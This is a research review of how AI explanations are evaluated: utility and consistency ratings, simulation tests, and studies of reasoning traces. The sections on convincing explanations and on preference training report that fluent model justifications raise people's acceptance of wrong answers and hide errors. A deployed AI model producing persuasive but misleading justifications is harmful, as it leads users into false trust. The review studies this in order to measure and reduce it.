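Two experiments from 2020 made many researchers doubt that perceived utility tracks actual utility. If it did, researchers would not need to collect judgements on right and wrong answers. The AI systems in the experiments are out of date, but the comparison between ratings and behaviour is still instructive.

Buçinca and colleagues showed people 24 pictures of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75 per cent of the time recommended an answer. In the main condition, 65 participants saw two types of explanation, one in each half of the study. One type listed the main ingredients the AI had supposedly recognised, and the other showed four meals it had supposedly classed as similar.

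People rated the AI as more helpful with ingredient lists than with similar meals (3.92 against 3.65 on a five-point scale, p = 0.06), and 68 per cent chose the AI with ingredient lists when asked which was more helpful. But when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer only 48 per cent of the time with ingredient lists, compared with 63 per cent with similar meals. When the AI was right, they did so 81 and 78 per cent of the time, not a significant difference. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.83 for ingredient lists and 1.10 for similar meals.

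In the same experiment, people who saw either type of explanation answered 74 per cent of the questions correctly, against 68 per cent for people who saw only recommendations. They also rated the AI as more helpful, at 3.78 against 3.26. Ratings therefore matched performance when comparing some explanation with none, but did not indicate which type of explanation was better at exposing errors.

Bansal and colleagues ran a larger study, with 1,626 people and an AI about as accurate as they were. They compared explanations with a display of the AI's confidence, which is a tougher baseline than a recommendation alone. On beer reviews, people's accuracy was 0.89 with the confidence score alone and 0.88 when the display also highlighted the words behind the AI's choice. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, although on book reviews the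 highlights raised it in both cases.

Bansal and colleagues also compared highlights chosen by an AI with highlights chosen by an expert. For beer reviews, 53 per cent of participants agreed that the expert's explanations had helped them solve the task, against 38 per cent for the AI's. For book reviews, the figures were 50 and 40 per cent. Accuracy did not differ significantly in either case. The ratings are weaker evidence than the accuracy results because they were analysed only after the fact and not tested for significance.

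Schröppel (2026) found a similar pattern with language models in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The study split a model's reasoning into labeled, self-contained steps with clickable references, so that people could check each step separately. Eighty participants each judged four answers to math word problems, two right and two wrong. One group saw the structured reasoning and the other saw ordinary reasoning traces.

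Participants gave the structured traces a mean rating of 5.83 for perceived usefulness on Davis's seven-point scale, against 5.43 for the ordinary traces. They judged 62 per cent of the answers correctly with structured traces and 68 per cent with ordinary ones, a difference that was not significant. Of the 37 people who saw structured traces, 13 recognised at least one wrong answer, compared with 24 of the 43 who saw ordinary traces. The structured responses were about three times as long, and Schröppel suggests that the length may have cancelled out the benefits.

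Both differences are uncertain, however. Given the standard errors, the true effect on accuracy could be anything from about 17 points worse to 5 points better. Schröppel tested the ratings with a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, and the behaviour with a two-sided one. A two-sided test of the usefulness ratings would have given a p-value of about 0.09. The study therefore shows that people can rate explanations as more useful without making better judgements, but not that the structured reasoning made their judgements worse.

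Ratings do sometimes agree with performance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60 per cent of the time. Their accuracy was 72.5 per cent with explanations from a language model, 55.5 per cent with explanations from experts, 48.5 per cent with the prediction alone and 47.0 per cent with predicted probabilities. They also rated the language model's explanations best for understanding, clarity and trust.

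People may notice large improvements, such as these 24 points, but miss small ones or ones that appear only when the AI is wrong. Most people can't tell during the task which of the AI's answers are wrong, so they have little chance to notice when an explanation didn't help them. The evidence is indirect, though, because none of these four studies used the wording of the 2022 utility item. Buçinca and colleagues asked whether the AI had helped, Bansal and colleagues asked whether the explanations had helped with the task, and Schröppel used a general usefulness scale.

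### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Language models make this problem more pressing because they can write a fluent justification for almost any answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how well people judge such answers when they have little chance of solving the problems themselves. High-school graduates saw difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's elite engineering institutes. Each participant judged four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

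There were 25 people in each of five groups. One saw only the answer. The others also saw the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer that another model had written afterwards, or arguments for and against it. The values of d′ here follow from the acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues report:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
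|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, so their d′ is as high as that of two-sided arguments. Palod and colleagues draw a sharper contrast than these figures support. They conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments improve people's ability to tell right from wrong. They also compute "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest for people who saw only the answer, at 47.3 per cent, and between 40.9 and 43.9 per cent for the other groups.

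The figures are also imprecise. Each group made roughly 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so the d′ values of two groups would have to differ by about 0.5 for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance. No two groups differ by that much. The two-sided arguments have the lowest rate of false acceptances, which makes them a promising candidate for a larger study, but people who saw them still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

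Other evidence that explanations persuade people is clearer. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and others in which a language model's explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations of varying persuasiveness appeared to increase reliance on the AI's predictions without a meaningful gain in accuracy. With persuasive explanations, participants also took longer to decide and their decision times varied more, and fewer of them outperformed the AI than with a neutral explanation or none.

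Training may make wrong answers harder to spot. Zhu and colleagues tested a small open model, Tulu 3.1 8B, at different stages of its training. They measured how often raters who saw the model's justification recognised wrong answers to grade-school mathematics problems that had fooled them, or a comparable rater, without one. The rate fell from 0.717 after the model had learned from example responses to 0.602 after the next stage, which trains a model towards responses that people prefer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this stage makes all justifications more fluent and so removes clues to errors. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to have lower v_bal scores. The raters in these comparisons were language models, whose judgements agreed only moderately with those of 19 students.

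Zhu and colleagues then tried to make the justifications more helpful. Adding new information worked. For mathematics, the model compared its solution with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to reveal inconsistencies. For factual questions, it used the results of an external fact-check. Changing the style of the justifications did not work, and neither did adding statements of confidence that matched the model's actual accuracy.

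The fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Warren and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that outside information may help people judge correctness. Explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation, and people found them more useful when the model's answer was correct. Participants' comments suggest that they often used the evidence to recognise explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

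### The verification argument

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer, and that for an isolated decision it matters little whether they show how the AI reached it.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI states that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can only trust the answer blindly, ignore it or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. They can then accept a valid path with little effort, or solve the maze themselves if the path is invalid. The person and the AI can therefore do better together than either would alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person. Fok and Weld compare this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding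 a way to colour a large network with three colours so that no neighbours match may take exponentially long, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each connection once.

Explanations of the same form can differ in whether they help people verify an answer. Highlighted words in a trusted encyclopedia can be enough to confirm where Albert Einstein was born. In a film review, they aren't enough to confirm whether the review is positive, because an enthusiastic opening may precede a damning conclusion. People can verify the answer to the Ghanzi question from its supporting facts, as in the Einstein case, provided that those facts include the sentence with the desert's area.

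Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 results from earlier studies. They count a result as a success if the person and the AI together outperform either one alone, which they call complementary performance. They judge that explanations let people verify the AI's recommendation in five cases, all of which were successes. The other 24 cases included 21 failures and three successes. In those three, people also achieved complementary performance when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

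The pattern depends on how Fok and Weld classified the explanations, and they already knew the results. For example, they classified the written reasons for LSAT answers in the study by Bansal and colleagues as not allowing verification, although a careful reader can check a logical argument. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a language model's reasons for LSAT answers helped people outperform the model that made the predictions. A defender of Fok and Weld's argument could reply that these reasons were easier to check. To test this, researchers would have to measure how checkable an explanation is before they know whether it helped, for instance by asking a separate group to find errors in it.

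Complementary performance is also a stricter standard than utility. In the experiment with meals, explanations raised people's accuracy from 68 to 74 per cent, but the AI alone achieved 75, so Fok and Weld count the result as a failure.

A person can sometimes use an explanation to catch an error without verifying anything. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer but highlights an area outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld accept this, but expect it to help only occasionally. An AI often makes a wrong decision for a credible reason, so the explanation doesn't reveal the error. It may also be right for a bad reason, and the doctor may then reject a correct diagnosis or have to start from scratch.

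Verification often works in only one direction. A valid path proves that a maze has a solution, but an invalid path doesn't prove that it has none. Similarly, finding the Kalahari's area in the supporting facts confirms the answer, but not finding it there leaves the question open. Explanations also can't verify some predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome depends partly on events that haven't happened. An explanation that only partly helps with verification can still be useful. Fok and Weld expect that highlighting 90 per cent of the path through a maze would save enough effort to improve decisions.

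### When the reader could not solve the task alone

Verifying an answer requires some knowledge of the task. Fok and Weld draw on research by the psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos into how groups solve problems. A group tends to adopt a correct solution if the members who could not find it themselves know enough to recognise it. Someone who cannot factor 8,633 may still be able to check the factors by multiplying 89 by 97, but someone who cannot solve a problem in quantum chemistry may also be unable to recognise a correct solution.

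A 6 out of 7 on the utility item may mean that readers checked the explanation and reached a verdict, but if they had no way to check it, the rating can mean only that the explanation sounded right. The item then measures plausibility, and a fluent explanation of a wrong answer should score about as well as one of a right answer. Readers who already know the answer may disagree with the item because they needed no help, or agree because they imagine the explanation would help someone else.

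Palod and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with each problem before showing them the AI's answer. When people said they knew the solution, they judged 80.0 per cent of bare answers correctly, and no type of explanation improved on that. When they thought they might solve the problem with more time, accuracy rose from 47.4 per cent for bare answers to 64.0 per cent with arguments for and against. When they could not solve it, accuracy was 46.7 per cent for bare answers and 58.9 per cent with the most helpful explanation, the reasoning trace. The largest gain was for people who knew something about the problem but not enough to be sure. These subgroups are small, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern fits the idea that explanations help most when readers can check a solution they would have struggled to find.

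In the study by Zhu and colleagues, students who had passed a test of mathematical ability correctly judged 83.6 per cent of answers to competition problems without a justification and 80.9 per cent with one. Language models that had to judge the answers without any reasoning of their own improved from 55.0 to 84.8 per cent when given the same justifications. A study with able participants and easy tasks can therefore show no benefit from explanations that would help other readers considerably.

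Researchers can make the ratings easier to interpret by first asking participants whether they know the answer or could work it out, as Palod and colleagues did. They can also include wrong answers whose explanations are as fluent as those for right answers. If people who cannot check the content give both kinds of explanation the same high ratings, the item measures how convincing the explanations are.

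### What counts as useful in different situations

The utility item applies when a reader wants to accept or reject an answer, but people also use explanations for other purposes. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 potential users of an investment tool how important 12 properties of explanations were in different situations. Both groups considered situations in which a person is making a decision, assessing what a system can do, adjusting how it behaves, learning about a subject or auditing a model. Experts who had developed models also considered improving one.

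For decisions, participants rated conveying how certain the AI is as the most important property of an explanation, with a mean of 4.31 out of 5. Openness about the explanation's own limits (4.24), faithfulness (4.22) and ease of understanding (4.07) followed closely. Completeness, meaning that the explanation covers everything the AI uses, scored only 3.34. For an audit, faithfulness was clearly first at 4.66 and completeness rose to 4.28, while ease of understanding fell to 3.60. For improving a model, the experts ranked faithfulness first, followed by stability, meaning that similar cases receive similar explanations.

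An explanation of the Ghanzi answer that listed every sentence the model used, in order of influence, might suit an auditor but frustrate someone who just wants to know whether 900,000 km² is right. An explanation that gave only the decisive sentence and noted that the system was unsure would suit that person but tell the auditor little about the model. If both people rated the two explanations on the utility item, the auditor's ratings would not measure how well either explanation serves an audit.

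Each expert considered one of five applications: investment, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis or the risk of reoffending. Their ratings differed significantly with the purpose of the explanation, but not with the type of application. A utility rating from a study of medical decisions may therefore apply better to loan decisions than to an audit of the same medical system. But Liao and colleagues collected opinions about imagined situations, and people may misjudge what would help them. For example, participants gave compactness a mean importance of only 3.09 for decisions, but they might have rated it higher if they had been given forty sentences of supporting facts to read.

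## Explanation consistency, or whether an explanation conveys how the model reached its answer

In the 2022 questionnaire, participants rate explanation consistency by whether the explanation helps them understand how the model came up with its answer. The name is easy to misread because the rating doesn't measure whether one thing agrees with another. Researchers also use "consistency" for at least four other properties of explanations.

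### Other meanings of "consistency"

Consistency across similar inputs means a system gives similar explanations in similar cases. If someone rewords the Ghanzi question as "How large is the desert around Ghanzi?", the system should still show the same supporting facts. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) cites a 2019 experiment by Camburu and others in which models produced directly contradictory explanations after a trivial change to the prompt. Detecting such inconsistency requires at least two explanations, whereas the 2022 item concerns only one.

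An explanation is consistent with the system's answer if it supports that answer. LocA measures a simple version of this by checking whether the answer appears in the supporting facts. Schuff and colleagues' 2022 paper uses the term "consistency analysis", apparently for LocA. A single sentence giving the Kalahari's area would be consistent with the answer "900,000 km²", but it wouldn't convey how the system got from Ghanzi to the Kalahari.

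Factual consistency means agreement with the facts the system received. A free-text reason that gives the Kalahari's area as 90,000 km² contradicts the Wikipedia article, but if the system had dropped a zero, that reason could still explain very well how it reached a wrong answer.

Consistency with prior beliefs means agreement with what the reader already thinks. Schuff and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Gonzalez and others in which belief bias, the tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions seem believable, affected which explanation method people preferred. This property is probably the hardest to keep from influencing the 2022 ratings, because people may feel they understand how a model works when its explanation resembles how they would have reached the answer themselves.

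### Perceived understanding and transparency

The consistency item measures only how much a person feels one explanation helped them understand one answer. Broader items cover the whole system, such as the one in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* about whether participants understood how the AI worked. After 25 answers, a person may feel that they understand a system quite well even if the latest explanation added nothing.

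Transparency is how open a system's workings are to inspection. It is a property of the system, and a transparent system can still be incomprehensible. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model's raw weights, the numbers that determine its computation. The weights are a perfectly faithful explanation, since they are the model, but people can hardly use them to predict what the model will do. A system that displayed its weights would be more transparent than one that displayed two supporting facts, but lay people would almost certainly give it lower consistency ratings.

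### Why a rating cannot establish faithfulness

The main objection to the consistency item is that participants see only the text, not the computation behind the answer. They have no basis for rating a faithful explanation differently from an unfaithful one with the same wording, so a high rating cannot establish that an explanation is faithful.

Schuff and colleagues' thought experiment of replacing the system while keeping the explanation therefore also applies to their own consistency item. Suppose system A identifies the desert that Ghanzi is in and looks up its area, while system B returns whichever figure is nearest to the word "desert". Both show the two correct supporting facts. A participant who gives A's explanation a 6 for consistency would also give B's a 6, believing that both systems connected the town to the desert, although only A did.

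Participants can also make the opposite error and give a low rating to a faithful explanation of a poor process. One participant in the 2022 study complained that an explanation "doesn't really state how it came up with this answer" and only described other fights. If the system had based its answer on those fights, the explanation would have been faithful.

The objection is weaker when participants have evidence beyond the text. Someone who could ask system B many similar questions would soon find an article in which the wrong figure stood next to the word "desert". The questions in the 2022 study were largely unrelated, so participants were unlikely to discover this. Identical wording is also an extreme case, and faithful explanations may read differently from unfaithful ones on average. If they do, ratings would carry some information about faithfulness, but researchers could learn this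 only by testing faithfulness separately and comparing the results with the ratings.

### The item as a measure of communication

A defender of the item can accept this objection and reply that the item measures communication. Schuff and colleagues draw on the psychologist Denis Hilton, who divided explaining into a diagnosis stage, in which the explainer works out what caused an event, and a presentation stage, in which the explainer conveys this to someone else. Presentation can fail even if diagnosis succeeded. In an earlier study by Schuff's group, for instance, irrelevant factors such as word length distorted what people understood from highlighted text.

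Schuff and colleagues also say they assume explanations are faithful and consider only qualities that people can judge without access to the model. The consistency item therefore measures how well an explanation is presented, and a separate faithfulness test has to check whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. This division is sensible if someone runs the second test. The 2022 study did not include one, so its consistency ratings show how well informed participants felt, not whether the information was true.

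Even as a measure of communication, the item is incomplete, because it records only whether readers feel that they understand what the explanation conveys, not whether they understand it correctly. Researchers have developed several behavioural tests of actual understanding.

### Predicting outputs on new and altered inputs

People who understand how a model reaches its answers should be able to predict some of them. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test this. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered input.

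Forward simulation is too easy if the explanation belongs to the input that people are asked about. Someone who reads "Ghanzi lies in the Kalahari, and the Kalahari covers 900,000 km²" can predict the system's answer without understanding the system at all. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore kept the explained inputs separate from the test inputs. Their forward test had four steps:

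1. Participants studied 16 inputs with the correct labels and the model's predictions.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the first 16 inputs again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the inputs from step 2 a second time.

The effect of the explanations is the change in accuracy between steps 2 and 4. Participants also saw the examples a second time, which may have improved their accuracy a little by itself.

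In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its correct label, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the altered version, first without explanations and then with explanations of the original predictions. Half of the alterations changed the model's output. A person who knows the right answers can predict an accurate model very well without knowing how it works, so Hase and Bansal balanced the data in both tests so that participants could not succeed by giving the correct label each time.

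In one example, the model classified the film review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers", among other changes, but kept "funny moment". LIME, an explanation method that estimates how much each word contributed to the prediction, showed that "funny" and "moment" had outweighed "sucks" in the original. This suggested that the output would stay positive, which it did. With explanations from LIME or from a method that shows a similar known example, five of six responses were correct, compared with three of six before the explanations.

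Most explanations were less helpful. Hase and Bansal tested five methods with 32 undergraduates, using film reviews and census records from which a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Without explanations, average accuracy was about 70 per cent in the forward test and 63 per cent in the counterfactual test. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11 points (95 per cent interval roughly 2 to 20). The similar-example method raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by almost 10 points (roughly 1 to 18). No other effect was statistically significant, and with 20 comparisons, one significant result would be likely by chance.

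Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?", which is very close to the 2022 consistency item. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted whether a person would correctly guess the system's output for the altered input. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points, and the result for census records was nearly the same.

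These intervals don't rule out a useful relationship. An increase of 5 points per step would mean a difference of about 30 points between the lowest and highest ratings. The study therefore gives no reason to trust the ratings as a substitute for the test, but it doesn't show that they are worthless.

### How correct an explanation has to be

Hase and Bansal compared explanation methods that differ in many ways. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, from March 2026, varied only how accurately an explanation showed what the AI had based its decision on. Its 200 participants saw jagged curves, which a simulated AI sorted into class A or class B. Each curve contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) that took up 15 per cent of its length, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heat map highlighted the region that had supposedly determined this decision.

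The researchers had built the curves themselves, so they knew where the decisive region was. They set correctness by shifting the highlighting sideways. At 85 per cent correctness, for example, 85 per cent of the highlighted area covered the peak or valley and the rest covered an irrelevant stretch next to it. Even with a fully correct heat map, participants still had to notice whether the curve rose or fell there to identify the class.

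Participants predicted the AI's decision for 20 curves and learned after each one whether they were right. They then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Correctness of explanations | Participants | Mean accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
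| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

The drops at 70 and 55 per cent correctness were statistically significant, but the comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive, since the true difference could range from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 2. Between 70 and 55 per cent, the researchers could rule out a further drop of 10 points or more. They take this as a sign of a threshold below which additional errors in the explanation matter little. However, accuracy at 70 per cent correctness was already so close to chance that it could hardly fall further.

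The averages also don't show a split among the 51 participants who saw fully correct explanations. Of these, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly, while many others did little better than guessing. When explanations were 70 or 55 per cent correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Lower correctness therefore reduced the number of people who worked out how to use the explanations. Even fully correct explanations weren't enough for some people, perhaps because they never connected the heat map with the curve. Across all four groups, 23 participants described only the highlighting when asked what pattern the AI used.

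The experiment also provides evidence on the objection to self-ratings. Participants could compare the explanations with the AI's decisions during training, so they could judge from more than a single text. Their ratings fell as explanations became less correct, but more than a third of the participants given the least correct explanations still felt they understood the AI, even though that group could barely predict its decisions. Among participants given fully correct explanations, the five ratings correlated with accuracy at between 0.28 and 0.43, but the correlations were close to zero for those who got fewer than 16 curves right.

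Prediction is also an imperfect measure of understanding. Of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct explanations, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two reported none. A test of prediction alone would have counted all 23 as understanding the AI. Some of the 11 who didn't name the right pattern may have learned to use the highlighting without knowing which pattern the AI used, and others may have struggled to put a shape into words.

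### Predicting a language model's other answers

Chen and colleagues adapted counterfactual simulation to explanations that language models write for their own answers. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about how the model answers such questions, even though "no" is correct.

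To test an explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write up to ten related questions. People then decided what answer the explanation implied for each one, or marked the question as one for which it implied nothing. Finally, the model answered the questions itself. Two scores follow from this:

precision = number of matching answers / number of questions for which people could infer an answer

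generality = 1 − average similarity between those questions

If people can infer an answer to six of the ten questions and the model gives the expected answer to five of them, precision is 5/6, or 0.83. One way to compute the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of content words they share by the total number of distinct content words in the two questions. "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one of three content words, so their similarity is 1/3. An explanation that allowed predictions only for these two questions would have a generality of 1 − 1/3, or 2/3. An explanation needs both precision and generality to be informative, since an explanation that applies to a single narrow question can be perfectly precise.

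Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. On yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, precision was between 77 and 84 per cent. In one case, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork, but denied that pork belly would be hard to find there. Explanations written before the answer were no more precise than those written after it. To check the method, Chen and colleagues also made a model justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent, so the test can detect explanations that don't fit the model's behaviour.

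People also rated how plausible the explanations were, based on their factual correctness and logical coherence. The correlation between plausibility and precision was about 0.02. Noise in the plausibility ratings can't explain this, because different people's ratings correlated at about 0.38. The raters did not answer the consistency item, but if consistency ratings depend largely on how coherent an explanation sounds, they would be just as poor a guide to precision.

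A wrong prediction doesn't always mean the explanation was at fault. Chen and colleagues imagine a model that explains an answer with the statement "Omnivores can use chopsticks". People infer that it would answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks, because pigs are omnivores. If the model lacks that fact, it may answer "no" without contradicting its explanation. A correct prediction also doesn't prove that the model computed its answer the way it described, since two different processes can lead to the same answers on ten questions.

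Developers can also use counterfactual simulation to train models. Hase and Potts reward a model for reasoning traces that let a second model predict the first model's answer to an altered question. In one setting, the original question includes a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and the altered question leaves it out. If the trace shows that the hint influenced the answer, the second model can predict that the answer will change. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, training improved the detection of such influences by about 35 points on a 100-point scale that also penalises false alarms. For more varied alterations, the accuracy of the predictions rose by only about 2 points. Training also did not help with hints against an answer. All the predictions came from language models, so the study does not show whether the new traces would help people understand the model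 better.

### Identifying which reasoning steps mattered

A person can also predict an answer correctly while misunderstanding how the steps of a reasoning trace depend on each other. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentence influenced a later one.

They defined influence by removal. A step is one sentence of the trace. An earlier step *c* influences a target step *t* if the model writes something with a different meaning in place of *t* once the researchers delete *c* and keep everything else:

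M(question, all steps before *t*) ≠ M(question, all steps before *t* except *c*)

Here M is the next sentence the model writes, and ≠ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The researchers set the model to always choose the most probable next word, so that random variation could not change the sentence. They excluded the step immediately before the target because the model would write it again if they deleted it.

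A language model rated the similarity of the original and new target sentences from 0 to 10. Levy and colleagues counted a score of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and discarded the cases in between. They checked 200 of these judgements by hand and agreed with all of them.

The traces came from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which had solved 15 grade-school mathematics problems. From these traces, the researchers made 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed the trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which influenced the target. Participants also saw how the target would begin if the influential sentence were missing. The 80 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, spent about an hour on the test and could earn a bonus for doing well.

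On average, participants chose the right sentence 29 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 25 per cent. The best participant reached 48 per cent and the worst 12 per cent. With 4,000 responses, the average was reliably but only slightly above chance on these questions. People with a background in science or technology did no better than others, and neither did people who expected to do well. Taking longer over a question didn't help either. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and that sentence was right for about 40 per cent of those questions.

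Participants were right 37.8 per cent of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9 per cent for Qwen3-32B. The Qwen3-32B figure is below chance, so something about that model's traces drew participants towards the wrong sentences.

One question suggests what this might be. A man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Many readers would probably choose the marked sentence that states the length of the sprints, but the right choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model started to plan what to work out first. Deleting the sentence about the sprints made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the distance in the original problem.

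Because the test deletes one sentence at a time, it misses any information that appears twice, since the model can use the other copy. A change in the target sentence may also affect only the order in which the model writes things down, not its final answer. A participant could therefore fail the example question and still understand that the model multiplied three numbers. Levy and colleagues point out that they used easy mathematics problems and two open models, and that each question covered a single direct influence between whole sentences. They also examined only how sentences in the trace influence each other, which is one part of the model's computation.

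Participants did not rate how well they understood the traces, so the study cannot show directly that people overestimate their understanding. It does show that educated readers could barely tell which sentence had influenced which in a fluent trace about simple arithmetic. A consistency rating of 6 or 7 for such a trace would be poor evidence that readers knew how its steps depended on each other. Levy and colleagues conclude that researchers should investigate reasoning traces instead of taking them at face value.

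### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

People can misunderstand a model even when its explanation is entirely faithful. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) ensured that their explanations were faithful by using two kinds of simple model whose workings are fully visible. The models estimated whether a person had a high risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose level and body mass index. Most of the 200 participants knew little or nothing about machine learning.

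Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: a bar chart of each measurement's overall importance to the model, a map of how the prediction changed as two measurements varied, a statement of the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, and the model itself as a diagram or formula. For each explanation, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to tell whether the first statement was true, but not the second. The bar chart, for example, showed that glucose mattered most, but not whether higher glucose raised or lowered the risk.

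People understood what the map and the bar chart conveyed fairly well. The first statement was judged correctly by 85 per cent of participants for the map and 68 per cent for the bar chart, compared with 53 per cent for the smallest change and 50 per cent for the model itself. Participants were much worse at recognising what they could not infer. The best result on the second statement was 39 per cent correct, for the smallest change. Participants who misread the bar chart or the model were also more confident than those who recognised the limits of these explanations.

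Xuan and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that the explanations people find easiest are also the most misleading. Participants rated the map and the bar chart as easier to understand, and more of them overinterpreted these two than the smallest change. But the results for these two were not significantly worse than for the model itself, which people found hard to understand. Each kind of explanation also had its own statements, some of which may have been more tempting than others.

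The broader finding is better supported, because people did worse on the second statement than on the first for all four kinds of explanation. It suggests that a faithful explanation and a high consistency rating are not enough. Someone may rate the bar chart highly because they wrongly believe it shows that glucose raises the risk. Researchers could add a few statements of this kind to the consistency item to learn what participants think they understood.

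*Explanation Navigator* (2026) examines how such misreadings arise by tracing how people reason when they look for something an explanation doesn't provide, and whether they notice the gap or fill it with assumptions. It then tries to correct their interpretations through conversation.

### Models of how people use explanations

Two studies from 2026 model how people get from an explanation to a prediction. The first, *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted an AI's decisions about, for example, the quality of a wine. Some saw attribution scores, which show how strongly each attribute of the wine counted for or against a decision. Others saw importance scores, which show only the attributes that supported the decision and don't reveal what the decision was.

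With attribution scores, all participants added up the evidence on each side, at least roughly. With importance scores, they used several strategies. Some looked for earlier wines with similar values on the most important attributes. Others remembered which answer each attribute usually supported and added up the scores accordingly. A few looked only for patterns in the scores and ignored the wine's values, which is a mistake because the importance of an attribute depends on its value. Some found the scores confusing and stopped using them.

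Rawshan and colleagues turned these strategies into a computer model of a person with limited memory. The model compares a new case *x* with each earlier case *x′* that it can still recall:

similarity(*x*, *x′*) = exp(−α × distance + A), with A = −½ ln(time since seeing *x′*)

The parameter α sets how quickly similarity falls as cases become more different. The second term represents forgetting, so a case seen four times as long ago counts half as much. The probability that the simulated person predicts "high quality" is the high-quality cases' share of the total similarity. The strategies differ in which attributes or scores they compare, and one adds up scores instead.

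The researchers then collected predictions from 335 people online and identified the strategy that best fitted each person's choices. When importance scores were shown, between 22 and 35 per cent of sessions, depending on the dataset, best matched a strategy that did not use them. Someone who sees only the accuracy could blame the explanation for errors that people made without using it. About 14 per cent of participants were best described as guessing at random.

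These classifications are uncertain because each relies on just 18 predictions. The model described people's choices better than three standard machine-learning methods, but for attribution scores, two of those methods did better on a measure that penalises additional adjustable parameters.

The adding-up strategy is also a reason to sometimes remove the explanation before the test. The attribution scores largely determine the AI's output, so a person can predict it by adding them up, without having learned anything about wine or the AI. When Rawshan and colleagues removed the scores, between 32 and 65 per cent of sessions still fitted the adding-up strategy, though people now had to recall or estimate the scores. People who had practised with explanations generally predicted better than people who had never seen any, which is better evidence that they had learned how the AI decides.

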